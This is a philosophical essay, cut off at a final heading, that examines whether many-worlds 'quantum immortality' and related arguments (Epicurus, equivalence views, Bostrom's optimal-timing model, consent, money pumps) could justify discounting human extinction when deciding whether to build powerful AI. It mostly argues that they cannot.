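The physicist Sean Carroll bases his argument on how people feel before anything has happened. It appears in *If You Existed in Multiple Universes, How Would You Act In This One?*, Lit Hub's extract from his 2019 book *Something Deeply Hidden*. He asks the reader to imagine a single world in which someone dies instantly and without warning. The person who dies cannot be upset afterwards, but most people would still object to the prospect of dying this way. They are alive now, and much of what they do depends on expecting a future. Carroll says they are entitled to object to losing that future, and that under many worlds they are equally entitled to want a long life for all their successors.

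An immortalist can again reply that experience continues in the surviving branch. This answers the comparison but not the point about entitlement. Carroll needs to show only that objecting to death in some branches is reasonable, and O'Brien doesn't deny it. In a private gamble, each person can therefore follow their own preference. The point matters much more when a developer makes a choice that could kill everyone, because the developer cannot dismiss other people's objections to dying as a misunderstanding of physics.

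Carroll also argues that one successor's good luck does not compensate another. Suppose a quantum measurement can come out up or down with equal weight. Before the measurement, a philanthropist offers a physicist a million dollars if the result is up, in return for one dollar if it is down. Carroll thinks the physicist should accept. But suppose the philanthropist arrives only after the physicist has seen "down", and asks for a dollar because the physicist's counterpart in the other branch is receiving a million. The physicist then has no reason to pay, because the two, though once the same person, are now as separate as identical twins.

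The example supports less than Carroll wants it to. He allows one successor's gain of a million dollars to outweigh the other's loss of one dollar as long as the choice comes before the split, and the choice to take a survival gamble also comes before the split. The value of the philanthropist's first offer is 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1, or 499,999.50 dollars, which counts both successors. The survival gamble is bad because the successor who dies also belongs in the sum, but the fact that the successors are separate does not establish this. An immortalist will say that the successor who lost a dollar exists and can complain, while the one who died instantly cannot.

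O'Brien himself relies on the same principle when he discusses an example by the philosopher Tim Maudlin. A student wants to study both physics and history full-time, and uses a quantum event to ensure that one successor studies physics and the other studies history. O'Brien doubts that an ordinary student would be satisfied, since each successor misses out on a subject and the other's degree doesn't make up for it. If he is right, he cannot also tell someone facing the gamble that the survivor's happy life makes up for the death. He has to say that there is nothing to make up for, which mortalists deny.

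Carroll has another reason for counting by weight. If every branch counted in full, a machine that only split the universe, again and again, would double the amount of good each time without affecting anyone's life. Multiplying the good in each branch by the branch's weight avoids this. The survival-only rule avoids it too, because splitting a world into identical copies leaves the average unchanged. The two rules give different answers only when some branches lose their observers, which the machine doesn't cause. Carroll also acknowledges that someone who cares only about equality might reasonably object to an experiment that gives one branch a great benefit and another a small one, even though nobody within a single world would be treated unequally. So he doesn't claim that weighted totals are the only thing a person could value.

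### Wallace's proof and where it starts

David Wallace has tried to show that anyone who chooses rationally must count branches by weight. His *Quantum Probability from Subjective Likelihood* (2005) presents a simpler version of Deutsch's proof, with weaker assumptions about rational choice. This approach infers a person's probabilities from their bets. If someone who wants money will pay at most 30 dollars for a ticket that pays 100 dollars when a measurement gives result A, she is treating A as 30% likely. The proof adds requirements on rational preferences, including diachronic consistency, and concludes that a person who accepts many worlds and knows the weights must bet as if the weights were probabilities.

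If the proof worked for every choice, it would settle the survival gamble. The person would have to give the branch where they die half of the total weight, multiply that weight by the value of dying, and include the result in their decision. But Wallace does not claim to have settled it, and according to O'Brien, his 2012 book *The Emergent Multiverse* offers no conclusive argument against people who expect to survive. Wallace explains his dislike of their view by pointing out, as Papineau does, that nobody can experience oblivion in a single world either. He also endorses Papineau's argument about renormalising too early.

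O'Brien thinks Wallace could not have got further, because the formal proof "begins too late". It starts with a set of possible rewards and works out how a rational person should weigh them against one another, but it does not determine what belongs in the set. Immortalists claim that oblivion does not belong there when a person is considering only their own experience. Similarly, a formula for averaging exam marks does not determine whether a teacher should excuse a missed exam.

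This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the proof alone refutes immortalism. A mortalist could add the requirement that a rational person put a value on every branch, including those they do not live to see. O'Brien accepts that this is possible but thinks it has serious drawbacks. The extra requirement isn't needed to derive the rule about weights, has no evidence behind it, and adds a fact about what people ought to value to a theory whose supporters admire it for assuming so little.

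Some mortalists would not want to rely on Wallace's proof. In *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation*, Mallah (2008) rejects the decision-theoretic approach and proposes to derive the weights from an account of how physical processes produce minds. Papineau holds that the rule needs no proof, so his view would not be affected if Wallace and Mallah both failed.

O'Brien concedes a good deal in his reply. He calls Wallace's derivation very strong for ordinary measurements, so he accepts that weights should govern choices among outcomes a person values. He also admits that immortalists who want to survive will do worse than mortalists when an outside observer counts how often they succeed, though he thinks this test assumes they want to survive in every branch. He gives no argument that a person who assigns a value to oblivion is mistaken.

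The last concession matters most for AI. Anyone who even slightly prefers that humanity survive already assigns a value to extinction. The formal proof then covers extinction, and if the proof is sound, they should count extinction by its weight. O'Brien's reply works only for someone who has no preference between a branch full of people and an empty one, apart from what each offers them personally.

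### Russian roulette for a dollar

Readers who replied to the forum comment about AI reached some of the same conclusions without the formalism. One said the commenter's argument applied equally well to Russian roulette. Suppose a person can get a dollar by accepting a five-in-six chance of death. In every branch where they still exist, they are alive and a dollar richer, so by this argument they should accept. The reader thought this was obviously wrong, because it can't be unreasonable to care whether one dies.

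The size of the risk makes no difference under the survival-only rule, as in the build-or-wait example. If the rest of a person's life is worth *L* and the dollar adds a small amount *d*, accepting is worth *L* + *d* and refusing is worth *L*. Under the standard rule, with death valued at zero, accepting is worth (*L* + *d*) ÷ 6. The offer only illustrates the two rules and is no reason to take such a risk.

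The reader added that if many worlds really did require people to accept, either it could not be coherently believed or people would have to rethink their preferences from the beginning. Neither is necessary, because someone who believes in many worlds can care about every branch in proportion to its weight. Peter Lewis had used a similar absurdity to argue against the physics. The reader's diagnosis is better, because the absurd advice comes from combining the physics with a premise about what matters, and the premise is easier to give up.

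If the physics did imply the absurdity, Papineau would count that against the physics. He argues that people's fear of death presumably evolved because it served their ancestors' interests, so a theory on which those ancestors would have been much better off without that fear is suspect. An immortalist could reply that evolution favours whatever leaves more descendants, regardless of what an individual has reason to want.

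Immortalists can give two reasons for refusing to play Russian roulette for a dollar. An ordinary game is not a quantum event, so there may be no branch in which the player lives, and the player may not want to cause their family grief. Neither reason applies when the event is quantum and would kill everyone, leaving nobody to grieve. A society that followed the survival-only rule would accept a 99% chance of extinction from a quantum event in exchange for making each survivor a dollar richer. Immortalists can accept this trade without contradicting themselves, so the objection cannot force them to change their minds, but anyone else considering the rule can see that they would have to accept the trade too.

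### Experiences and states of the world

Another reader in the same discussion distinguished values about experiences, such as wanting more pleasure, from values about how the world is, whether or not one is there to see it. If the argument from many worlds succeeded, it would be excellent news for people's values about experiences, which they could still satisfy in the branches where they survive. But the reader wrote that values about states of the world "will not be at all consoled".

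The reader suspected that human values are a mixture and suggested an evolutionary reason. Each additional experience of sexual pleasure would once have tended to produce more offspring, so a desire for the experience was enough. A mother's love had to respond to how her children were actually doing, even when she expected no further experiences of her own. This is speculation about human evolution, but the distinction doesn't depend on it. A dying parent who signs papers to provide for her children wants them to be provided for, and would not be satisfied with a drug that made her believe she had signed.

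An immortalist can argue that these values are satisfied too. If many worlds is true, a flourishing human future exists in some branch, so anyone who wants such a future to exist has what they want, however many other branches are empty. The forum commenter may have meant this.

If society waits to build powerful AI, some branches will have a flourishing future, and the same is very probably true if it builds. Things will also go terribly in some branches either way. A person who wanted only that a good future exist somewhere would therefore have no reason to prefer building to waiting, or to do anything else about AI. But people who want humanity to flourish usually want it to be likely, and under many-worlds the closest they can come to that is to give more weight to the branches where it happens. The dying parent wants the same for her children, so she would not tear up the papers on learning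 that a stranger will look after them in one branch in a trillion.

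## Arguments for discounting extinction that need no quantum mechanics

Someone who believes in a single world can still argue that extinction matters less than people think. An ancient argument is that death does not harm the person who dies. Some modern philosophers add that people who are never born lose nothing, and some writers on AI argue that everyone alive will die soon anyway unless a new technology prevents it. But most of these arguments only make extinction seem less bad, and someone could consider it much less bad without accepting the survival-only rule.

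### Epicurus and the loss of a good life

In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, the Greek philosopher Epicurus advised his reader to get used to believing that death is nothing to us, because good and evil require awareness and death ends it. He added that death is absent for as long as a person lives, so it never troubles anyone who exists. He thought it foolish to dread something that will cause no distress when it arrives.

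Like immortalists, Epicurus started from the fact that nobody experiences being dead, but he did not conclude that people should expect to survive. He wanted them to enjoy a mortal life by "taking away the yearning after immortality".

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel gives the best-known reply in *Death* (1970). He accepts that being dead has no bad features of its own. If death is bad, it is bad only "because of what it deprives us of", the good that a longer life would have contained. A woman who dies at thirty but would have had fifty more happy years is worse off for dying, although she never experiences the difference. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 45 Chapter Summary*, a study guide to the essay, reports that Nagel thinks it unreasonable to count only experiences as misfortunes. Similarly, a man whose brother cheats him out of an inheritance has lost it even if he never finds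 out.

Epicureans answer that there is no time at which the woman suffers this loss, since she has lost nothing before she dies and no longer exists afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) describes several attempts to find the time at which death makes a person worse off. Epicureans also point out that nobody minds not having existed before they were born, and ask why the time after death should be any different. Nagel answers that death takes away time the person would otherwise have had, whereas nobody lost anything by not existing earlier. The dispute is still open. Rubio (2021) argues that the deprivation account fails to explain why death is bad, and that its rivals fail too.

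A society deciding whether to build powerful AI doesn't need to settle whether death is bad, because the people deciding are alive and, as Papineau pointed out, choices depend on differences in value. Continuing to live only has to be good for them to have a reason to prefer it to dying, and McMahan (1988) discusses the possibility that it can be good even if death is not bad.

An Epicurean who accepts this gives annihilation a value of zero. Annihilation already had that value in the build-or-wait example, where waiting scored 60 and building 45, so the Epicurean waits.

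A more extreme Epicurean could refuse to make the comparison. People want an umbrella if it rains, but they don't want it to rain so that they can use the umbrella. Someone whose wishes about life were all of this kind would want her life to go well for as long as she had one, but wouldn't care whether it continued. She would follow the survival-only rule, judging building only by how good life is for the survivors, and would build because 90 is more than 60.

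Very few people are like this. Such a person would have no reason to want a longer life, or to avoid a painless fatal accident on a day when she was enjoying herself. Epicurus compared life to food and said the wise choose the most pleasant time, not merely the longest. A developer who set extinction aside on these grounds could promise survivors more pleasant lives but could not count extra centuries of life as a benefit.

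### Going extinct and being extinct

Extinction involves the deaths of the people alive at the time, and it also prevents anyone from being born later. The philosopher Émile Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, calls the process in which people die "going extinct" and the state that follows "being extinct". Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it caused suffering or cut lives short against people's will, but philosophers disagree about whether being extinct is also bad.

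People who hold what Torres calls an equivalence view think extinction is exactly as bad as the deaths and suffering it involves, and that the absence of later generations adds nothing. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that if everyone freely decided not to have children, nothing bad would have happened, even though humanity would eventually disappear. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reached a similar conclusion from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. She argued that if a principle permitting extinction had no unwanted effect on anyone alive, nobody would have grounds to reject it. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who wanted to maximize total happiness, took the opposite view and called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

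The British philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated the disagreement by comparing three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. With a population of eight billion, the first war kills 7.92 billion people and the second kills 80 million more. If only deaths count, going from peace to the first war is 99 times as bad as going from the first war to the second. Parfit thought the second step was much worse, because the 80 million survivors of the first war could rebuild and have descendants. Torres reports the astronomer Carl Sagan's estimate that about 500 trillion people would be born if humanity lasted another ten million years at a constant population.

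If Parfit's conclusion is wrong, extinction is far less bad than he thought, but it still matters, because an AI that killed everyone would kill eight billion people. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, calculates that even a one-in-a-million chance of this amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. He is wary of relying on calculations that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss, but thinks people worried about AI need not argue about distant generations when everyone now alive is in danger. Torres, who holds a qualified equivalence view, wants strong efforts to prevent such a catastrophe, and adds that people who knew the world was ending might despair in a way that no ordinary disaster would cause.

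An equivalence view, which holds that only going extinct can be bad, comes close to indifference about extinction only when combined with the Epicurean view that death does not harm the person who dies. Torres considers an AI that kills everyone instantly, without pain or warning. Someone who holds the equivalence view but thinks death harms the person who dies could still call this bad, while someone who holds both views would find nothing bad in it. Together, the two arguments make annihilation neutral at most.

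Who counts as an existing person is also less clear than it seems. Suppose someone today starts a chain of events that will kill everyone in ten years. In a forum discussion of this case, one participant distinguished three ways to count the victims: only those alive now, everyone alive when the deaths occur, or everyone alive then plus the descendants they would have had. A girl born next year will be nine when she is killed. People who don't count children who are never born can still count her, and the participant guessed that few would leave her out.

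Torres also describes philosophers, such as David Benatar, who think that an empty world would be better than one with people in it, usually because life contains so much suffering. These philosophers place a high value on the state of being extinct, so they are not ignoring extinction. Most of them also condemn any extinction that involves killing people, so a developer could not use their view to justify risking one.

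The forum post *The AGI Optimist's Dilemma* argues more broadly that if human life has no objective worth, an AI that destroyed the world would destroy nothing of value. A reader replied that survival can be important to us without being objectively important. Even if the argument held, it would remove the reasons for building AI as well as the reasons for caution.

### Deaths that were coming anyway

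The blogger Nicholas Decker's *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* reverses the title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book about superhuman AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Decker accepts that AI might wipe out humanity, but argues that people should worry less about it. Everyone alive is going to die anyway, so extinction, he writes, is "simply the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen". He thinks the only plausible way to prevent those deaths is to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can.

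A murder victim would also have died eventually, so the killer only changes the date. People object to murder because that date matters a great deal to the victim, who might have lived another forty years. If dates didn't matter, AI would also have much less to offer. A successful AI might postpone death by centuries without abolishing it, since even someone who no longer aged could still die in an accident.

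Decker adds that he assigns not existing a value of zero rather than a negative one, and thinks this supports developing AGI. But whether it does depends on the values assigned to the alternatives, and in the build-or-wait example a value of zero supported waiting.

His better argument appeals to what people want. He believes everyone alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality, since they already accept small risks for much smaller pleasures. He leaves out people who do not yet exist, partly because nobody could ask them. Any change to the world alters who meets whom and when children are conceived, so a world without AGI would contain different people from a world with it.

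This is a reasonable way to think about the choice, but it no longer treats death as unimportant. People would want the immortality in Decker's bargain because they want to go on living, and the same wish is a reason to avoid the risk. The size of the risk also matters. That people drive to work doesn't show they would accept a one-in-two chance of dying for anything. A reader commented under the essay that if only people alive now count, moving their deaths forward becomes "a really big deal".

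### How much risk a longer life is worth

The philosopher Nick Bostrom works out the bargain in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). His earlier writing did much to persuade people that extinction would be terrible because of all the generations it would prevent, but here he considers only the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) to a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette.

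His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Let *L*₀ be the number of years that a person can expect to live without it, *L*₁ the number if it succeeds, and *x* the chance that it kills everyone at once. Launching increases life expectancy if:

(1 − *x*) × *L*₁ > *L*₀

which is the same as:

*x* < 1 − *L*₀ ÷ *L*₁

If success raises a person's remaining life from 40 years to 1,000, the highest acceptable risk of death is 1 − 40 ÷ 1,000, or 96%. At that risk, launching offers a 4% chance of living 1,000 more years, which averages 40 years, the same as without launching.

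Bostrom uses 1,400 years because healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have about a 0.07% chance of dying each year, and someone whose risk stayed at that level would live about 1,400 years on average. This gives a limit of 97%. He also multiplies the years by their quality, to allow for life after AI being better as well as longer. The limits below follow from his formula, starting from 40 years.

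| Remaining life if AI succeeds | Highest acceptable risk if life is as good as now | Highest acceptable risk if life is twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 67% |
| 1,000 years | 96% | 98% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 99% |

Bostrom counts annihilation in full as a loss of life, so he is not applying the survival-only rule, although his high figures look like it. Annihilation enters his average as zero further years for everyone, and is outweighed only because success is worth so much. If the risk in the 1,000-year case were 99%, launching would be worth an average of 10 years, and a person using Bostrom's formula would refuse because not launching is worth 40. Someone following the survival-only rule would compare 1,000 years with 40 and accept.

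New evidence also affects the two approaches differently. If doctors discovered that AI could add only 20 years to people's lives, Bostrom's limit would fall from 96% to 33%. Under the survival-only rule, the choice would not change, because 60 years is still more than 40.

### What the 96% depends on

The calculation treats the thousandth year of a life as worth as much as the coming year. Most people don't value years this way. As Bostrom points out, few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. He also uses a curve from health economics research, on which doubling a person's remaining years makes them worth only about 67% more in total. This curve lowers the limit in the 1,000-year example from 96% to about 91%.

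Impatience makes a much bigger difference. Suppose a person cares 3% less about each year than about the year before, even ignoring the risk of dying in the meantime. With the constant death rates Bostrom assumes, the last centuries of a long life then count for almost nothing, and the limit drops to about 44%. If life after AI were twice as good, the benefit would begin at once and the limit would rise to about 72%.

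Bostrom discusses a "full cup" view, on which a life can be complete: dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but living far beyond it adds little. A thirty-year-old with 40 years left who took this literally would gain nothing from a longer life, and would accept no risk from AI unless it also made life better. Bostrom rejects the view because he thinks illness and loneliness, which a successful AI could cure, are what make people tire of old age. He cites a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients over eighty would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

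The estimate of 40 remaining years could be too low. If medical advances made without superintelligence slowed ageing and raised remaining life to 200 years, the limit in the 1,000-year example would fall to 80%. One participant in a forum debate proposed spending the AI industry's research budget on ageing instead, and another replied that money has never produced medical progress that easily.

Everything above leaves out future generations, and including them changes the answer far more than any other adjustment. Sagan's 500 trillion people, living for 100 years each, would live a total of about 6.25 million years for every person alive today. Suppose that a person values those years as much as her own, and that the later generations will exist, equally well off, in any future that avoids extinction by AI. Launching then gains 960 years if it succeeds and loses more than six million if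 it fails. The highest acceptable risk falls from 96% to about 0.015%, or one in 6,500, solely because future lives are counted. It would be higher if AI also protected humanity from other dangers or made later lives much better, so someone who counts future people need not oppose AI.

### Now, later or never

The 96% limit applies to a choice between launching now and never launching. A society can also launch later, after more research has made AI safer. Some people alive today will die during the wait, and in his next model Bostrom weighs those deaths against the improvement in safety.

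Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and let *r* be the continuous rate at which the risk from AI falls. His solution amounts to launching when the risk has come down to:

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

With his figures of 40 and 1,400 years, *m*₀ is 0.025 and *m*₁ is about 0.0007. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 19%. At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points. This would raise the chance of success by roughly the same proportion as ordinary deaths during that year would reduce the number of people who live to benefit.

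Suppose the risk is 50% today and would fall to 19% in a little over nine years. Launching now gives an average of 700 years of life, far more than the 40 expected without a launch, so the simple model favours launching now. Waiting until the risk has fallen gives about 910. A person who would accept a 97% risk if the only alternative were never to launch should therefore, for entirely selfish reasons, refuse a 50% risk today.

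The best delay depends on how fast research makes AI safer. If the risk falls by only 1% of its value each year, waiting helps so little that it is best to launch once the risk reaches about 69%. If the risk halves every year, it is best to wait until it reaches about 3%, which doesn't take long. Bostrom finds that the best delays are usually a few years, and that long ones make sense only when the risk starts very high and falls at a moderate pace. He suspects that safety research will go fastest after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it widely, because they can then study the system itself. If he had to give any advice, it would be to move quickly to that point and then be ready to pause.

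These results bear on a forum debate about whether people who discount future generations should hurry to build AI. One participant thought it unreasonable to ignore future people, but said that anyone who did should prioritize making the current generation immortal, and that building AGI was probably the best way to do it. Such a person might agree to delay AI only if each year of delay reduced extinction risk by more than one percentage point. The participant warned that a society that accepted a 1% risk of extinction every year for the sake of speed would more likely than not be extinct within a century. Its chance of surviving a hundred such years is indeed only about 37%.

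Another participant answered that the choice doesn't repeat in this way, because people no longer have to trade safety against speed once a safe superintelligence exists. This participant thought a delay of about ten years would probably make sense even for someone who cared only about people alive today, particularly if researchers could use weaker AI systems to reduce deaths in the meantime. The first participant also thought that rushing as fast as companies now do would be a mistake on that view. They disagreed about how long to wait, but neither thought that leaving out future generations justified ignoring the danger.

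### Other people's consent

Patients choose whether to have an operation, but a company that launched superintelligence would expose everyone to the risk, including people who had refused. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who reaches a drawbridge as it begins to rise and offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would say no. He observes that the driver at least asked them, while the heads of AI companies have asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

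If everyone affected by a large project could veto it, as patients can veto their own treatment, no such project could ever go ahead. Without that veto, some people would bear the risk without having agreed to it. Häggström concludes that informed consent in the medical sense doesn't suit decisions on this scale. He asks instead for democratic consent, given by voters who understand the danger, in elections where it is a main issue.

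The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that each person decide on a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction they would accept in return for the benefits of AI. His own is 2%, well below Bostrom's break-even. Häggström doesn't give a number, but warns against applying the limit separately to each new model. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

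Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, later criticised Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He expects that most ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, and that few would accept even 1%. He also objects that many people care about generations that don't yet exist. Bostrom considers people's love for their relatives, but he counts only living relatives and argues that the wishes of the old for the young and of the young for the old roughly cancel out.

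Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any policy, and when he introduced *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the LessWrong forum, he reminded readers that it leaves out other important factors. Häggström thinks these caveats let Bostrom publish an argument for haste without taking responsibility for it. That complaint is about how people will use the paper and doesn't affect the arithmetic. The objection about consent does restrict what the arithmetic can justify, because each limit in the table is for someone with a particular age, state of health and attitude to risk. Bostrom expects the old and the sick to favour an earlier launch than the young and healthy.

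Developers may be the wrong people to choose for everyone. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish people who valued their own survival should be willing to gamble even more. Under Bostrom's formula, an executive who has ten years to live and hopes AI will give him 1,000 would accept a 99% risk of death. That does not entitle him to impose the same risk on a neighbour who would refuse even 1%.

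## Whether the survival-only rule gives consistent choices

Most of the objections so far appeal to values that a committed immortalist can reject. Another test is to accept the immortalist's values and see what happens when people apply the survival-only rule to several decisions. If the rule gave conflicting advice about the same choice, or led its followers to give a trader money for nothing, it would be a poor guide even for someone who cared only about survivors.

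### When leaving out annihilation is harmless

To prove that the two rules agree when every option carries the same chance of annihilation, let that chance be *q*, below 100%, and let *x* again be the value of annihilation. If the survivors' average is *s*₁ under one option and *s*₂ under another, the difference between the standard values of the two options is:

[(1 − *q*)*s*₁ + *qx*] − [(1 − *q*)*s*₂ + *qx*] = (1 − *q*)(*s*₁ − *s*₂)

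The annihilation term is the same for both options, so it cancels out when they are compared. Because 1 − *q* is positive, the first option has the higher standard value exactly when *s*₁ is higher than *s*₂, which is also when it ranks higher under the survival-only rule. The proof works for any value of *x*, so even someone who thinks extinction is the worst possible outcome can leave it out of a choice like this.

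A government choosing between a hospital and a railway can ignore the risk of vacuum decay, because neither project affects it. If the hospital is worth 70 and the railway 60, a 20% chance of vacuum decay narrows the gap between them from 10 to 8 but cannot change which is better.

Society can also ignore a risk that is the same for every option, even when other risks differ. Suppose that an asteroid has a 20% chance of killing everyone whether society builds a powerful AI or waits. With annihilation valued at zero, the standard value of building falls from 45 to 36, and that of waiting falls from 60 to 48. Both fall by a fifth, so waiting is still better and the asteroid makes no difference to the decision. The AI's risk does matter, because building adds a 50% chance of annihilation that waiting doesn't. Ignoring that risk as well would require a separate reason, which the proof doesn't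 provide.

### Destruction that improves the score

Now suppose that society could build the AI together with an imaginary device that annihilates everyone if the result is the fair world. The device raises the chance of annihilation from 50% to 60% and leaves the 40% chance of a flourishing world unchanged.

| Option | Standard value | Survival-only value |
|---|---|---|
| Build without the device | 40 + 5 = 45 | 45 ÷ 0.5 = 90 |
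| Build with the device | 40 | 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100 |
| Wait | 60 | 60 |

If extinction didn't count, a higher chance of it wouldn't change the score. Here it raises the score, because the fair world was lowering the average. A school that leaves missed exams out of its average mark could raise that average in the same way, by keeping its weaker pupils at home.

Destroying a possible outcome raises an option's survival-only value whenever that outcome is worth less than the option's average. A society that could attach such devices to any outcome would destroy all but the best and rank options by their best possible result, however unlikely. Suppose that waiting has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a world worth 101 and otherwise leads to one worth 60. With a device that destroys the outcomes worth 60, waiting has a survival-only value of 101 and beats building, even though its standard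 value falls to about 0.0001.

Suppose people find themselves in the fair world, and the device has a 1% chance of failing. They will be living in a world worth 50 whether they switch the device off or leave it on and survive. The survival-only rule therefore gives both choices a score of 50, so under it they should not pay even a penny to switch the device off, although one might expect them to switch it off.

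O'Brien's restriction, which applies the rule only to a person's own experience, helps some people avoid this result. If a person's own experience makes up a share *e* of what they value, the device changes the value of building from 45 + 45*e* to 40 + 60*e*. This is an improvement only if *e* is above one third. The threshold for choosing building over waiting is the same, so anyone willing to build would want the device too.

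The rule gives a reason to cause extinction wherever life would otherwise be only middling, though the forum commenter offered it as a reason not to worry about extinction.

### A coin toss before the decision

The rule has a different problem when people plan ahead. Suppose society will toss a fair coin. Heads leads to a bad outcome that people survive, worth −10. Tails leads to the familiar choice between building and waiting. Before the toss, society considers what to do if the coin lands tails.

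If society plans to build, there is a 50% chance of −10, a 20% chance of the flourishing world, a 5% chance of the fair world and a 25% chance of annihilation. The outcomes with survivors contribute −5 + 20 + 2.5 = 17.5, and their combined probability is 75%, so the survival-only value is 17.5 ÷ 0.75, or about 23.3. If society plans to wait, everyone survives and the value is −5 + 30 = 25. Planning to wait is therefore better under the survival-only rule. But once the coin has landed tails, building is worth 90 under the same rule and waiting is worth 60, so society builds.

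| | Standard value before the toss | Standard value after tails | Survival-only value before the toss | Survival-only value after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 17.5 | 45 | 23.3 | 90 |
| Wait | 25 | 60 | 25 | 60 |

Society learns nothing surprising between the two decisions. It knew the coin might land tails, and the facts about AI have not changed. Under the standard rule, society should wait both times.

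The rule in effect gives extinction a value of 23.3 before the toss and 90 after tails. Building beats waiting only when that value is above 30, so the choice reverses. The heads outcome lowers the first figure, although people who get heads never face the choice about AI. If heads were worth 10 instead of −10, a plan to build would score 36.7 and a plan to wait 35, so society would plan to build from the start.

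### How a trader could exploit the reversal

Economists and philosophers usually derive the standard rule from four axioms about preferences, which Gustafsson (2022) lists in *Money-Pump Arguments* as completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. The survival-only rule violates independence in the coin example. If someone prefers *A* to *B*, independence requires them to prefer a gamble between *A* and some third thing, *C*, to a gamble between *B* and *C* at the same odds. Here, *A* is building, *B* is waiting and *C* is the bad result on heads. The survival-only rule ranks building above waiting, but reverses that ranking when each comes with an equal chance of −10.

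The rule also breaks completeness, the requirement that a person be able to compare any two options. It gives certain annihilation no score, so it cannot rank that outcome above or below a world of misery.

A money pump is a series of trades that each look good to the person making them but together leave that person poorer for nothing. *Money pumping*, a forum post on the axioms, argues that anyone who violates independence can be exploited this way once part of a gamble has been settled. In the coin example, a trader could offer, before the toss, to lock society into waiting for a fee worth 1 in every outcome. Society would then get −11 on heads and 59 on tails, which averages 24. It knows that without the lock it will build, which scores 23.3, so it pays. Yet it could have waited without paying and got −10 or 60, so it loses 1 however the coin lands.

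The trader can then charge society again. After tails, society values building far more than waiting, so it will pay another fee of 1 to have the lock removed. It ends up building, as it would have done without the trader, but is 2 poorer if anyone survives. A society that followed the standard rule would wait with or without a lock, so it would buy neither service.

### What an immortalist could answer

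Gustafsson discusses two influential objections to arguments like this one, that people might avoid exploitation by using foresight and that they might avoid it by making a plan and sticking to it. With foresight, society would avoid the second fee, because it would not pay for a lock that it expected to pay to remove. If the lock were unbreakable, society would still pay the first fee, because foresight is the reason it wants the lock. Gustafsson's *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* similarly describes the usual defence of independence as an argument that, in some sequence of choices, anyone who violates it would have to act against their own preference.

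Sticking to a plan, which philosophers call resolute choice, works better. A resolute society would wait after tails even though building would then score 90, and no trader could exploit that society for profit. Gustafsson argues against resolute choice in a full chapter, but even if resolute choice is rational, it does not justify leaving extinction out.

To see why, let *V* be the survival-only value of the best available plan, which is 25 in the coin example. No plan can have a higher average than *V*. For any plan, the sum of *p* × *v* over the outcomes with survivors is therefore at most *V* times the probability of survival. Adding *V* times the probability of annihilation to both sides gives:

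(sum of *p* × *v* over outcomes with survivors) + (probability of annihilation × *V*) ≤ *V*

The left side is a plan's standard value when extinction is worth *V*, and only the best plan, or plans tied with it, can reach *V*. So the resolute society chooses exactly as if it followed the standard rule and gave extinction a fixed value of 25. After tails, it would score building at 45 + 0.5 × 25 = 57.5 and waiting at 60, so it would wait.

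Resolute choice makes the rule consistent by giving extinction the same value throughout, but that value depends on prospects that may have nothing to do with AI. A society with a happier alternative if the coin lands heads could have a *V* above 30, and would then build the AI.

An immortalist might instead deny that a loss seen from an earlier standpoint matters. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* is a forum post about evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that a person would be most pleased to learn they had taken. The post argues that a sure loss seen from a standpoint before someone knew they existed is irrelevant if they were never in that position. This might help someone born after the coin toss, but the society in the example exists before it. In the discussion of the post, its author advises people who can change how they will choose later to commit to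 the policy that looks best by their present beliefs, which would give this society a reason to become resolute.

Someone who can be exploited over time isn't always irrational. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* discusses Reflection, the principle that people should already believe what they expect to believe later. An argument from exploitation supports the principle, but there are convincing counterexamples. A woman who expects to be drunk tonight, and to feel certain that she can drive safely, should not start believing it this afternoon. She can ignore her later opinion because she knows alcohol will have caused it. An immortalist has no similar reason to distrust either of the rule's answers in the coin example, since both follow from the same facts and values.

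The reply that best fits O'Brien's position is that annihilation isn't something a person can receive from a gamble, so independence should apply only to gambles that someone is certain to survive. The survival-only rule satisfies independence for those gambles because it gives them the same scores as the standard rule. But this defence covers only choices on which the two rules already agree, and society's decision whether to build isn't one of them. An immortalist who gives up independence for that decision cannot also use Wallace's proof to justify the branch weights, because the proof relies on consistency over time.

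### Choosing without anthropic probabilities

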